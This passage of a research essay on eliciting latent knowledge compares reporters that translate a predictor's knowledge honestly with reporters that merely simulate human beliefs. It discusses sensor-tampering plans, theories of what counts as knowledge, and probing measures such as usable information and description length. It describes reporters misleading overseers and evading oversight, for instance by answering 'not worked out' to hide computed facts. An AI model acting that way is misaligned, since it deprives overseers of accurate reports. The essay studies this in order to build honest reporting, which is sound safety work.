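M may also be enormous. On each step, an active object can carry on as before, emit a D or emit another moving object called an E. If emitting something leaves it active, 20 steps allow 3²⁰ histories, about 3.5 billion, without counting any in which it decays. If human inference really checks each of them, the translator becomes the slower reporter only for patterns of more than 3.5 billion cells. (The published pseudocode actually starts human inference from the predictor's prior, over cell histories. That looks like a slip, since the text describes people reasoning about objects.)

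Christiano and colleagues take x to be small. Counting the live cells in a block means reading every cell in it, including the cells of any pattern it contains, so this step alone could take longer than the translator's check. The assumption still holds because the predictor has already worked out what the sensors show in each history, in order to discard the histories that don't match. The simulator can reuse those results without recomputing them, even though, on the optimistic view, reusing the predictor's work is the translator's advantage.

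A sensible simulator wouldn't follow the pseudocode anyway. Once the predictor has taken a whole video into account, every cell history left in its posterior produces the same observations. Human inference then gives the same result for all of them, and the simulator needs to run it only once:

translator: N × n

simulator: M × h

The computation the simulator needs now depends only on the human's model, as in the general argument. This counterexample is stronger than the one Christiano and colleagues wrote down, because the translator's computation grows with the number of possible worlds as well as the size of the pattern.

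But the translator can also take shortcuts. Instead of using all N histories, it can draw 1,000 at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and its estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the exact answer, however large N is. It can also stop checking a pattern at the first cell that doesn't match, so it needs to read all n cells only when the object is there. A reporter under a speed penalty might check only 50 well-chosen cells, get every training question right, and later mistake a decoy for the object because the decoy matches on those 50. That reporter neither imitates human beliefs nor translates honestly, so a comparison of the two pure types doesn't cover it.

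Christiano and colleagues claim only that translation could be slower in such a world. Their example supports that claim but gives little evidence of how often this would happen. They admit that an AI that models the world as particles isn't a very realistic example, and that the mismatch couldn't grow forever because the physical world has finite complexity. If the mismatch did arise, they would expect the right translation to be relatively easy to pick out. They worry much more about a predictor whose internal workings don't correspond to anything people would recognize as a more detailed or more abstract version of their own concepts.

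### A predictor that keeps a list of claims

With the predictor in the Game of Life, a given cell of the grid always has the same place in a history, so the translator can find it there. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the 197 proposals the contest received, describes a predictor that has no such fixed places.

This view comes up in response to proposals to limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter can read. In one version, the reporter gets a small, fixed set of activations for each question. That might work in the Game of Life, where a question about one place at one time depends on a fixed neighborhood of cells. But a predictor might instead keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language. Where it stores a given fact could depend on which other facts it detected first, or on details so unimportant that the position is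 essentially random, so no one could say in advance which activations will hold the answer to a question.

If a predictor's activations were a list with a million slots, its claim about the diamond could be in a different slot for each video. On one video, the predictor detects the guard first, and the claim goes in slot 4,012. On the next, it detects a flicker in the picture, and the claim goes in slot 77,310, while slot 4,012 holds something about the lighting. The claim is easy to read on any single video once its slot is found. But no single slot or fixed direction in the activations holds it across videos, so a linear probe trained on many videos would find little or nothing, even though the predictor does represent the diamond's location.

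A reporter can still find the claim by searching, though a bigger predictor presumably has a longer list to search. The search might be short. If the predictor uses its own claims, it must have some way of retrieving them, and a reporter could use the same method. With a well-ordered index, 20 steps are enough to find one entry among a million. But the index would follow the predictor's own concepts, so to answer a question about a diamond, the reporter would have to work out which of those concepts to look up. If several entries together imply that the diamond is gone but none of them states it, the reporter would have to infer this.

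Lists of claims are also a problem for another type of proposal. One contestant suggested penalizing a reporter that changes its answers a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. In a list of sentences, only adding the word "not" can turn a description of a safe diamond into a description of a stolen one. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, so it would incur the penalty.

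The argument doesn't depend on Bayes nets. ARC's contest rules say that it also considers predictors that deduce conclusions from premises generated by a neural network, and such a predictor could naturally keep track of these as a list of claims. This design is hypothetical, and ARC doesn't claim that existing networks store facts this way.

If the useful activations can be anywhere, the reporter has to choose where to look next based on what it has read so far. According to the Alignment Research Center, that freedom brings back a counterexample from the ELK report, because predicting what people will believe can take fewer activations than working out what is true. In the example, a robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond in place, and goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the reporter has read the claim about the camera, it can already predict that people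 will think the diamond is safe. To determine whether the diamond is safe, it has to keep reading until it reaches the claim about what the robber did. If training penalizes the reporter for each claim it reads, and stopping after the claim about the camera gave right answers on the training questions, the reporter will learn to stop there.

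## The view that an answer never computed is not knowledge

On the third view, a reporter can't hide an answer that the predictor never worked out. In the example of the replayed camera feed, the predictor represents the thief's route and the guards' timetable but never computes whether the thief gets away. A report that the predictor has no answer to that question is accurate. Answering it would take a new inference, and a reporter isn't dishonest for not making one.

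Whether this is right depends on what we count as knowing, and logicians and philosophers had several incompatible answers to that long before ELK.

### Knowing a fact and knowing what follows from it

The standard logic of knowledge counts against the third view. In the approach the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in the 1960s, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits their information. Anything that follows from such statements is also true in all those worlds, so the person knows it too. Anyone who knows the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win, even though nobody has worked it out. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. The posterior in a Bayes net has the same property, because the net and the observations fix a probability for every variable whether or not anyone computes it.

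In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds to be true, from implicit beliefs, which are whatever follows from them. The predictor explicitly holds the route and the timetable, and only implicitly holds that the thief escapes. In these terms, the third view limits honesty to explicit beliefs. That seems too narrow when the missing inference is tiny. If the thief reaches the east exit at 9:05 and a guard stands there from 9:00 to 9:10, it would be strange to excuse a reporter for not combining these facts.

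Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi's notion of algorithmic knowledge (1994) takes computation into account. Each agent has an algorithm that answers questions with "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the agent knows what its algorithm can confirm. An agent therefore knows whether the guard meets the thief if it can compare two times, but it doesn't know what an encrypted message says if it can't break the cipher.

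This fits ordinary usage better, but it is awkward to apply to a predictor, whose algorithm takes footage and actions and returns a video, and never takes a question about thieves. On a strict reading, the predictor has no algorithmic knowledge of anything people want to ask about, even facts it stores in a single neuron. The predictor and reporter together do have an algorithm that answers questions, but what they know depends on how much computation the reporter is allowed to add, which is the point in dispute.

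### Explicitness as the cost of use

Stored and uncomputed answers may differ only in degree. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit. The cube root of 125 is 5, but you have to calculate the 5 before you can use it. Kirsh measures how explicit information is by how much computation a particular user needs to extract it. The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 is also 5, and for most people that is a much less explicit way to write it, though someone who has memorized the powers of 5 can recall the answer.

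On this account, the same activations can make a fact explicit for one reader and leave it implicit for another. The diamond's place on the grid, for example, is more explicit for a reporter that checks positions in parallel than for one that checks them one at a time. So we can't say whether the predictor made a fact explicit without specifying the reader, which could be the reporter or the predictor's own later layers.

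Kirsh also proposes a cutoff that counts information as explicit only if a user can extract it in constant time, meaning the time doesn't grow with the amount stored. Reading one known position on the grid meets this cutoff, but scanning the whole grid doesn't. Searching a well-indexed list of claims also fails, because the number of steps grows with the list, though it reaches only about 40 for a trillion entries. It would be odd to deny that a predictor knows something it can retrieve in 40 steps, so the cutoff looks too strict as a test of knowledge.

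Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, describes an older and stricter account from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. On this account, a content is explicit only if the system contains a distinct physical symbol that encodes it by its form. Fodor argued that a thought can cause something only through the form of a symbol, so every thought that plays a causal role needs one. Steiner doubts that brains encode content this way. He describes storage in which the same units help represent several contents at once and no unit means anything alone. A network that stored "the diamond is gone" like this would have no separate symbol for it, but the stored fact could still change the predicted video.

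Having a symbol isn't enough for knowledge either. Steiner points out that people never explicitly know most of what their visual system processes, even though the brain represents it.

### The chess program that gets its queen out early

A description of a system can be true and useful even if the system stores nothing that matches it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which the designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helps an opponent, who can usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but the rival program contains nothing like that sentence.

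Cummins describes several ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out early. It might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring favors aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will regularly turn to the queen too soon. Or its opening tactics might be weak enough that good opponents can draw the queen out, so that the cause is partly how its opponents play. The program might even execute a rule to move the queen early without representing that rule as something it could reason about. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but has no belief about stretching. For knowledge or belief, he requires a representation that exists in the system while it runs, can serve as a premise in reasoning, and can be revised in light of evidence.

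These conditions support the third view. The predictor has no representation of the thief's fate, so it has no belief about it. But another of Cummins's examples is a problem for this view. A program for diagnosing faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. While it is checking capacitors, the stage it has reached carries the information that the power supply works, although this isn't written anywhere in its memory.

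A predictor could carry information about tampering in the same way. Suppose it has a routine for predicting replayed footage, and runs it only after detecting signs that someone has switched the feed. The routine's activity then carries the information that the camera is compromised. This may not be a belief by Cummins's conditions, since nothing represents the tampering as a premise. But a reporter could read this information with very little work, by checking which part of the network is active, and the owner of the vault would very much want to know it. It seems wrong for the reporter to omit it just because the network has no symbol for "tampering".

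### ARC's test for knowledge

ARC doesn't require an AI to have stored an answer in order to know it. To show that a training method fails, its researchers try to construct a case in which the AI gives one answer while knowing that another is better. They list features that would make such a case convincing: the question is about something definite in the world, the two answers are very different, people roughly understand the observable effects of the thing in question, and the AI understands how people use the relevant words.

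The remaining conditions concern the computation. The fact must affect the loss. Some feature of the AI's computation must track the fact reliably, and this tracking must lower the AI's loss. The feature must also do this on the particular input, so that the AI's output gets a much lower loss than it would have if the other answer had been true.

A "feature of the computation" can be almost anything, such as one neuron, a pattern across a million grid positions, or the fact that a certain routine is running. An answer spread across the computation can therefore count as knowledge, and so can the information about tampering in the last example. The thief's fate doesn't count, because the loss no longer depends on it.

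The list isn't a definition. ARC says that the features aren't necessary for knowledge, that it can't test for them in an arbitrary case, and that the final decision rests on human judgment. It expects a formal definition only once someone has solved the problem. ARC argues that it can proceed without one because the proposals so far fail in cases where nobody seriously doubts what the AI knows. That is a reasonable way to reject methods, but it gives little guidance on when to accept one.

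One of ARC's examples shows how much an honest reporter may have to piece together. In it, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and never treats a chair as one lasting object. No variable holds "same chair", but the reporter still ought to say yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, because people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair. If someone had swapped it for an identical copy, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

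The reporter does not have to report everything. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain lead him to say "7" when asked for a random number. ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people had no better account of the choice before. But suppose a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts and makes him say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The explanation that he learned it at school is now false, and a reporter that offers it has failed. In both cases, the test is whether the ordinary human explanation is wrong, regardless of where the AI keeps the answer.

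### Demski's levels and Christiano's reply

Demski sorts notions of knowledge into three levels by how much they require of a reporter. The most demanding is probabilistic knowledge, under which the predictor knows whatever someone could infer from its internal activity. If the predictor knows how a row of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to know how they will fall. This again amounts to logical omniscience, which Demski considers intractable. He doesn't mind that the reporter would know more than the predictor, because the danger is that the reporter knows less.

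The middle level is computationally accessible knowledge, meaning that a version of the predictor not far from the actual one, in computational terms, could report the answer. If you own a book that explains a fast sorting algorithm, you can look it up when you need it, so in a practical sense you know how to sort quickly. If your copy is encrypted, you don't. As a first attempt at a definition, Demski considers programs that read a full record of the predictor's computation and return two bits. One bit indicates whether the program can decide the question in this situation, and the other gives the answer. The predictor has "L-knowledge" of a fact if some such program can decide it and satisfies

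K + log T < L

where K is the length of the program, T is its running time and L is a chosen limit. The program has to be right whenever it claims it can decide. Otherwise a program that always returned "yes" would count as knowledge whenever the answer happened to be yes.

The formula adds very little for running time, because it counts only the logarithm of T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest translator takes 100,000 bits to write down and runs for 10¹⁰ steps. With logarithms to base 2, its total is about 100,033. A program that tries every key of a 128-bit cipher might take 20,000 bits and 2¹³⁸ steps, for a total of 20,138. Any limit that admits the translator also admits this codebreaker, though no computer could ever finish running it, so the owner of the encrypted book would count as knowing its contents. Demski accepts definitions that count too much as knowledge, but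 nobody could train a reporter to meet this one. A separate cap on T, set relative to the predictor's own running time, would exclude the codebreaker.

The least demanding level is knowledge of knowledge, at which the predictor must also know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but makes the same predictions as ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer chemistry questions correctly, but the actual person doesn't know that. Demski suggests that deception requires this level, because to deceive you I have to know that I could have told you the truth. He has no formal definition of this level.

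Christiano replied with his definition based on use, which counts X as known only if the predictor uses it to lower its loss. He thinks this requires less of a reporter than the middle level does, because the predictor must use the information, not just have access to it. He doesn't think the definition exactly matches knowledge of knowledge, since a predictor's behavior could depend on an estimate of X without the predictor having any insight into that dependence. He also notes that ambiguous cases are a bigger problem for people who argue that ELK is impossible, because their examples often leave it unclear whether the model knows.

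It isn't obvious that everything a predictor uses is accessible in Demski's sense. Demski makes a related conjecture that if an AI's plans rely on X in an important way, then it has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that covers L-knowledge would catch an AI that exploits facts people lack. In a separate danger that Demski calls negligence, a burglar fools the sensors and the AI lets it happen because its reward doesn't change. The definition based on use is least helpful there, since the AI may have no reason to act on what happens to the diamond.

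### A predictor with one diamond variable

*Is ELK enough?*, an essay responding to the ELK report, illustrates these differences with a predictor. A plan tampers with every sensor in a way the sensors can't reveal, then keeps feeding them whatever they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. After that, anything may happen to the real diamond, as long as the sensors never return to normal.

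A "lazy" predictor would stop tracking the real diamond, which can no longer affect the video. It would still have to predict the diamond in the false footage, which behaves just as the real one would have if left alone. So it would reuse its model of the real diamond for the simulated one and keep a single diamond variable. The essay claims only that such a predictor is possible, accurate and somewhat more efficient than one that tracks both diamonds.

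When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator looks up that variable and answers yes, even if the plan has a robot arm carry the real diamond out of the door. The plan contains everything needed to work this out. Whether the predictor knows it depends on the definition:

| Account of knowledge | Where the real diamond is | That the sensors are false |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit belief; probabilistic knowledge | Known | Known |
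| Computationally accessible knowledge | Known if a short, fast program can follow the real diamond | Probably known |
| A distinct symbol (Fodor and Pylyshyn) | Not known | Known only if it has its own symbol |
| A premise for reasoning (Cummins) | Not known | Known only if the predictor can reason from it |
| Use to lower the loss (Christiano, ARC) | Not known | Known |

The last three rows support the third view about the real diamond. But that view justifies giving no answer, and this reporter answers "yes." The variable it reads no longer represents the real diamond, so the predictor has no belief that the real diamond is safe, and the reporter is wrong to attribute one to it.

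*Is ELK enough?* suggests asking a different question, such as whether someone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have detected the tampering, since its shortcut works only if the sensors never recover. But the essay then describes a plan that builds a second AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what this AI will do, only that the sensors will keep showing a diamond, much as you can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess without predicting his moves. It may never work out whether the second AI tampers with the sensors, so the overseers would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper. The essay raises the concern that overseers would keep needing new questions and would have to think of each one in advance.

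One of ARC's remarks suggests a way to shorten the list. ARC most wants to know *why* the camera shows what it shows, especially whether the ordinary explanation is correct. It would accept "by chance" or "for reasons you couldn't understand" from an AI that can't explain further, as long as the AI doesn't claim that the diamond is on screen because it is in the vault. In both plans, the predictor predicts the picture for some other reason, and its shortcut relies on that reason. A single question about causes might therefore cover both cases, if the reporter can find that reason in the activations.

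A commenter on the essay objected that an AI can't exploit a fact it doesn't know, so a predictor that doesn't know the diamond is missing can't use that fact to betray anyone. The essay's author replied that a separate planner might know what the predictor doesn't. The commenter then described a design in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their layers, and the author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply there. Sharing layers answers the worry about betrayal, but the SmartVault's owner can still lose the diamond without being betrayed or lied to. The search over predicted videos can pick the plan with the robot arm even if no part of the system has worked out where the diamond goes.

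### Belief as a causal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal account of belief and honesty. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility it receives. One diagram describes how the world really works and another describes how the agent takes it to work. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's own diagram and observations:

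Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′

For example, a soccer referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake. A referee who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen took bribes is also honest.

The definition covers single assertions, which is how language models usually answer, and not degrees of confidence. In the vault example, the honest answer is "theft" if the predictor's posterior for theft is 90 percent and "no theft" if it is 40 percent. An owner who hears only "no theft" will approve a plan with a 40 percent chance of losing the diamond. The direct translator in the ELK report would give the owner that probability.

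Friedl and colleagues side with Hintikka on uncomputed answers. The diagram determines a probability for the thief's fate whether or not the agent calculates it, and they assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model. They set aside cases where one agent reasons better because it has more computing power. They also assume that the agent's diagram contains the same variables as the real one. The lazy predictor violates that assumption because it uses one variable for two diamonds. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask what an honest answer would be when the question concerns something missing from the agent's model.

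Their impossibility theorem is therefore about a different difficulty. It covers training that rewards answers according to an evaluator's best guess and does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them in some other situation, such training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The theorem does not cover methods that favor one way of computing an answer over another, such as a speed penalty.

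The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network for a representation that meets four standards: accuracy, coherence (its probabilities should fit together), uniformity (it should work the same way across subjects), and use (the model should draw on it). They don't think accuracy or coherence is enough on its own, since many internal structures could be approximately coherent without being beliefs. An answer the network never computed fails all four standards because there is no representation to test.

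Uniformity is the relevant standard for spread answers. A predictor that writes each claim into whichever slot is free could use its claims constantly and still lack a uniform code at any fixed place. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity departs from some popular definitions of belief, and that on many accounts a belief needs no internal representation. They want uniformity partly because it would let researchers discover a model's beliefs in new domains. Uniformity is therefore a good test of whether a probe will generalize, but its absence is weak evidence that the model doesn't know something.

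### What the reporter must do

Some of these disagreements are only about the word "knowledge". One researcher may say that the predictor knows whether the guard catches the thief, and another that it only has the information needed to work it out. They may both still want to train the reporter to compare the two times and answer.

The two standards for knowledge require different reporters when the answer is spread out. If knowledge requires a stored symbol, the predictor with a million grid positions doesn't know whether the diamond is in the vault, and its reporter may decline to scan them. By ARC's criteria the predictor can know, since the positions help it predict the video, and a reporter that declined would fail. The counterexample to the speed penalty, in which translation has to read a large share of the predictor, involves answers of this kind. The third view therefore removes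 that counterexample only if knowledge requires a stored symbol, which the examples of the chess program and the chair make hard to defend. The view is much stronger for facts that no longer play any part in the prediction.

For those facts, the reporter needs a way to say that the predictor didn't work out the answer. A reporter that can only say yes or no has to guess, and the lazy predictor shows how it could guess wrong. But training this third answer is difficult. To label an example "not worked out", people would have to know what the predictor computed, and they built the reporter to find that out. A dishonest reporter could also give this answer to avoid reporting something the predictor did work out, and the overseers couldn't easily tell.

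If the answer were reliable, the vault could reject every plan that received it. That would rule out both plans that defeat the lazy predictor, without anyone having to think of the right follow-up question. It would also rule out some harmless plans, such as switching the cameras off for repairs while the diamond stays in place.

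## How to measure whether a probe reads an answer or computes it

When a probe gives the right answer, the network may already have computed it, or the probe may have worked it out from the network's activations. A reporter that can output "the predictor didn't work that out" has to distinguish these cases, as does anyone who treats a successful probe as evidence that a network knows something. Researchers have used three measures from information theory to do this, but they give different results even on a very small example.

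Suppose a corridor light outside the vault has eight switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others. The predictor holds each switch's position in a separate activation, 1 for up and 0 for down. The camera can't see the light, so the predictor doesn't need its state and never computes it. Someone then asks whether the light is on. The answer depends on the parity of the eight bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

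### Mutual information ignores who does the work

The entropy of an unknown quantity, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which entropy falls once something else is known:

I(light; activations) = H(light) − H(light | activations)

The first term is 1 bit. The second is zero, because the eight positions determine whether the light is on. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and it would also be 1 bit if the predictor had an activation for the light itself. So this measure doesn't distinguish an uncomputed answer from a localized one.

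A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the problem general. Applying a function to data can't increase the data's mutual information with anything else:

I(fact; f(input)) ≤ I(fact; input)

A network's activations are a function of its input, so they contain no more information about a fact than the input does. A probe with unlimited power would do at least as well on the raw footage as on the predictor's activations.

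In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, an early language model. If every sentence produces different activations, a mild assumption, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach researchers only about the language. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between a network encoding a property and a probe learning it.

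Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about a word's part of speech, and compared this with a baseline that ignores the rest of the sentence. BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages. In the other six it was slightly lower, which the inequality rules out for exact values. They attribute this to limited training data, and leave to future work the task of defining how easily a probe can extract information.

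Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that mutual information also assumes the reader knows the true probabilities. In the vault example, this assumption hides much of what the predictor contributes. The predictor has already been trained on a great deal of footage, while a new probe on raw video would have to learn how cameras fail from a few labeled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure how much information an agent can extract after seeing a limited amount of data. By that measure, processing can make data more informative, and extra information can hurt an agent that has too few examples to learn from it.

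### Usable information limits the reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), builds the limit on the reader into the definition. A researcher first chooses a family V of permitted probes. Each probe f takes either some data x or no data at all, written ∅, and assigns a probability to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family achieves:

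H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over the probes f in V

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for probes that get no data. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must let a probe ignore its data, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the data can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents usable to a reader who can't break the cipher.

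Suppose the permitted probes for the corridor light are logistic and compute σ(w · x + b), like the linear probes described earlier. The best one sets every weight and the constant b to zero, so it always answers 50 percent. At those settings, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on switch i is proportional to the average of (0.5 − y) × xᵢ, where y is 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off. The light is on in exactly half the cases with switch i up, so this average is zero. The slopes for the other weights and for b are also zero. Because the log loss of a logistic probe is convex (bowl-shaped), it is lowest where all the slopes are zero. The loss there is 1 bit, the same as with no data, so the usable information is zero.

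Measuring accuracy instead of log loss would give a different impression. A rule that answers "on" when three or fewer switches are up, and "off" otherwise, is right for 163 of the 256 possible settings, or 64 percent. A logistic probe can't use this rule to reduce its log loss, because its confidence has to increase as the number of switches that are up moves away from the cut-off, and it is often wrong there. Probes that allow any cut-off and any probability on each side of it would get about 0.06 bits, so even a small change to the probe family changes the result.

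Now allow probes with one hidden layer of eight rectified-linear units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Write r(z) for max(0, z) and s for the number of switches that are up. The first unit computes r(s), the second r(s − 1), and so on up to r(s − 7). The output layer combines them:

f(s) = r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) − 2r(s − 3) + 2r(s − 4) − 2r(s − 5) + 2r(s − 6) − 2r(s − 7)

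This function rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, and keeps alternating until it reaches 0 at s = 8. With three switches up it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and with four it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. To get a probability, the probe subtracts one half, multiplies by a large number and applies σ. Multiplying by 20 brings the log loss below 0.0001 bits, and larger factors bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

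If the predictor had an activation for the light, the logistic probe would also get 1 bit. So a logistic probe distinguishes a predictor that computed the light's state from one that stored only the switches, while a probe with eight hidden units doesn't.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, whereas Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from a sample gets close to the true value as the sample grows, provided the family of probes isn't too rich. But usable information depends only on the best probe in the family, so it doesn't reflect how complicated that probe is or how many examples it takes to find it.

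### Description length charges for the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov (2020), evaluates a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit labels with its help. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations for a set of examples, but only the sender has the labels, which must be sent in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

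One way is to send the probe and then whatever corrections the labels need. Sending every weight at full precision would be wasteful, so Voita and Titov use a variational code, in which the sender describes each weight only as precisely as the labels require:

code length = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, and β is the sender's distribution after training. KL(β ‖ α) measures how far β has moved from α, and is the number of bits needed to send the probe.

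The other way, the online code, never transmits the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block. The total message is shorter when the probe learns from few examples.

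For the corridor light, suppose there are 10,000 labeled examples. The total depends enormously on how the sender and receiver learn.

| Method of coding the labels | Bits |
|---|---|
| No learning | 10,000 |
| Logistic probe on the switches | About 10,000 |
| Probe with eight hidden units, sent as 81 numbers of 16 bits | About 1,300 |
| Memorizing the label for each of the 256 settings | 256 |
| Learner that considers only parities | 8 |
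| Naming the right activation, if the light has its own | About 3 |

The learner in the fifth row assumes that some subset of the switches controls the light and that the light is on when an odd number of the switches in that subset are up. There are 256 possible subsets. If an example's label follows from earlier examples, it takes no bits to send. Otherwise, the label rules out half of the remaining subsets and takes one bit. After eight labels of this second kind, only one subset is left, so the labels take eight bits in total, the same as sending the subset outright.

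Based on the last two rows, the predictor saves a reader only about five bits by computing the light's state, while based on the logistic row it saves almost 10,000. Both figures are correct for their readers. The first is small because a reader who already suspects a parity rule has very little left to learn. A shorter code also doesn't show that a reader has found a general rule, since the memorizing reader's code is shorter than that of the hidden-unit probe as sent here, yet it has no rule that would carry over to a ninth switch.

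Even for a fixed learner, the number of examples can change which representation gives the shorter code. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show this with parity in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Suppose that instead of the switches the predictor stored a noisy guess about the light, right 90 percent of the time. Each label would then take about 0.47 bits to encode, however many came before it. For 10 examples, the guess needs 4.7 bits and the switches need nearly 8. For 1,000 examples, the guess needs 469 bits and the switches need 8. Whitney and colleagues therefore set an acceptable error and measure either the number of examples needed to reach it or the total excess loss along the way. If the limit is 0.1 bits per label, the noisy guess never reaches it.

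On real networks, code length shows differences that accuracy barely registers. Voita and Titov probed ELMo, another early language model, for parts of speech. Accuracy was 93.7 percent on the layer that sees each word by itself and 97.5 percent on the next layer, while the variational code fell from 163 to 85 kilobits and the online code from 173 to 96. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, though it surprised Voita and Titov because earlier experiments on images had not shown it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses description-length probes, also cites those image experiments as a reason to prefer the online code.

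### The waterfall that plays chess

None of these measures directly compares what the activations contribute with what the probe could do alone. An argument about waterfalls makes that comparison.

Some philosophers, including Hilary Putnam and John Searle, have argued that a waterfall can count as performing any computation. Someone could take a large set of its possible starting states, each leading to a different final state, and label each starting state with a chess position and its final state with a good move in that position. Under those labels, the waterfall plays chess. These philosophers conclude that what a computation is about depends entirely on an outside observer.

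The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a move. They would need one procedure to turn a position into a starting state and another to turn the final state into a move. To label the states this way, though, someone has to know the good moves already. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, an equally good program without one would need similar time and memory, which would mean that the translation finds the moves and the waterfall contributes nothing.

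He hasn't proved this, but complexity theorists had already dealt with the same difficulty. They call a problem P-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They show this by translating every other polynomial-time problem into it. If the translator could use polynomial time, it could solve the original problem without using the target problem, and every problem would qualify. The usual definition therefore gives the translator very little working memory. In general, a translation is evidence of a real connection only if the translator is too weak to solve the original problem on its own.

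A logistic probe can't compute the light's state from the switches, so if it succeeds on a network that receives the switches as input, the network must have done some of the computation. But if the question is whether at least five switches are up, a logistic probe can answer it from the raw positions by giving each switch a weight of one and setting the cut-off at 4.5. Its success on the activations then doesn't show that the network computed the answer. Whether a probe can compute an answer itself depends on the question, so even a linear probe may be doing more than reading.

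Some researchers say that a network implements an algorithm if they can map its activations onto the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. They even found perfect matches for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. As training went on, however, simpler maps were enough. So the existence of a map is weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm, but the complexity of the simplest map does reflect what the network has learned.

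### A test of the cost saved

These arguments suggest a practical test, which compares the cost of answering with the activations to the cost of answering without them:

cost saved = C(question | input) − C(question | input and activations)

Here C is the minimum amount of resources a probe needs to answer accurately enough, and both terms must measure resources the same way and require the same accuracy. If the saving is close to zero, the probe computed the answer itself. If the first term is large and the second is small, the probe reused computation that the network had already done.

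Usable information gives a version with the budget held fixed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a quantity for what a limited reader can get from one variable beyond what it gets from another. Taking the input as the second variable, this is

H_V(answer | input) − H_V(answer | input and activations)

In the corridor light example, suppose that recognizing the eight switches in raw footage takes 10⁹ operations and combining their positions takes seven more (these numbers are invented). A predictor that stores only the positions saves a probe 10⁹ operations, and one that also computes the light's state saves 10⁹ + 7. The test therefore gives nearly the same result for both, although only the second predictor computed the answer.

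This is arguably the right result for an honest reporter, because the part that takes the most computation is done and the reporter can easily finish the rest. To find out whether the predictor took the last step, one can change the baseline and compare the number of operations needed to answer from the switch positions with the number needed to answer from all the activations. The saving is then zero for the first predictor and seven operations for the second.

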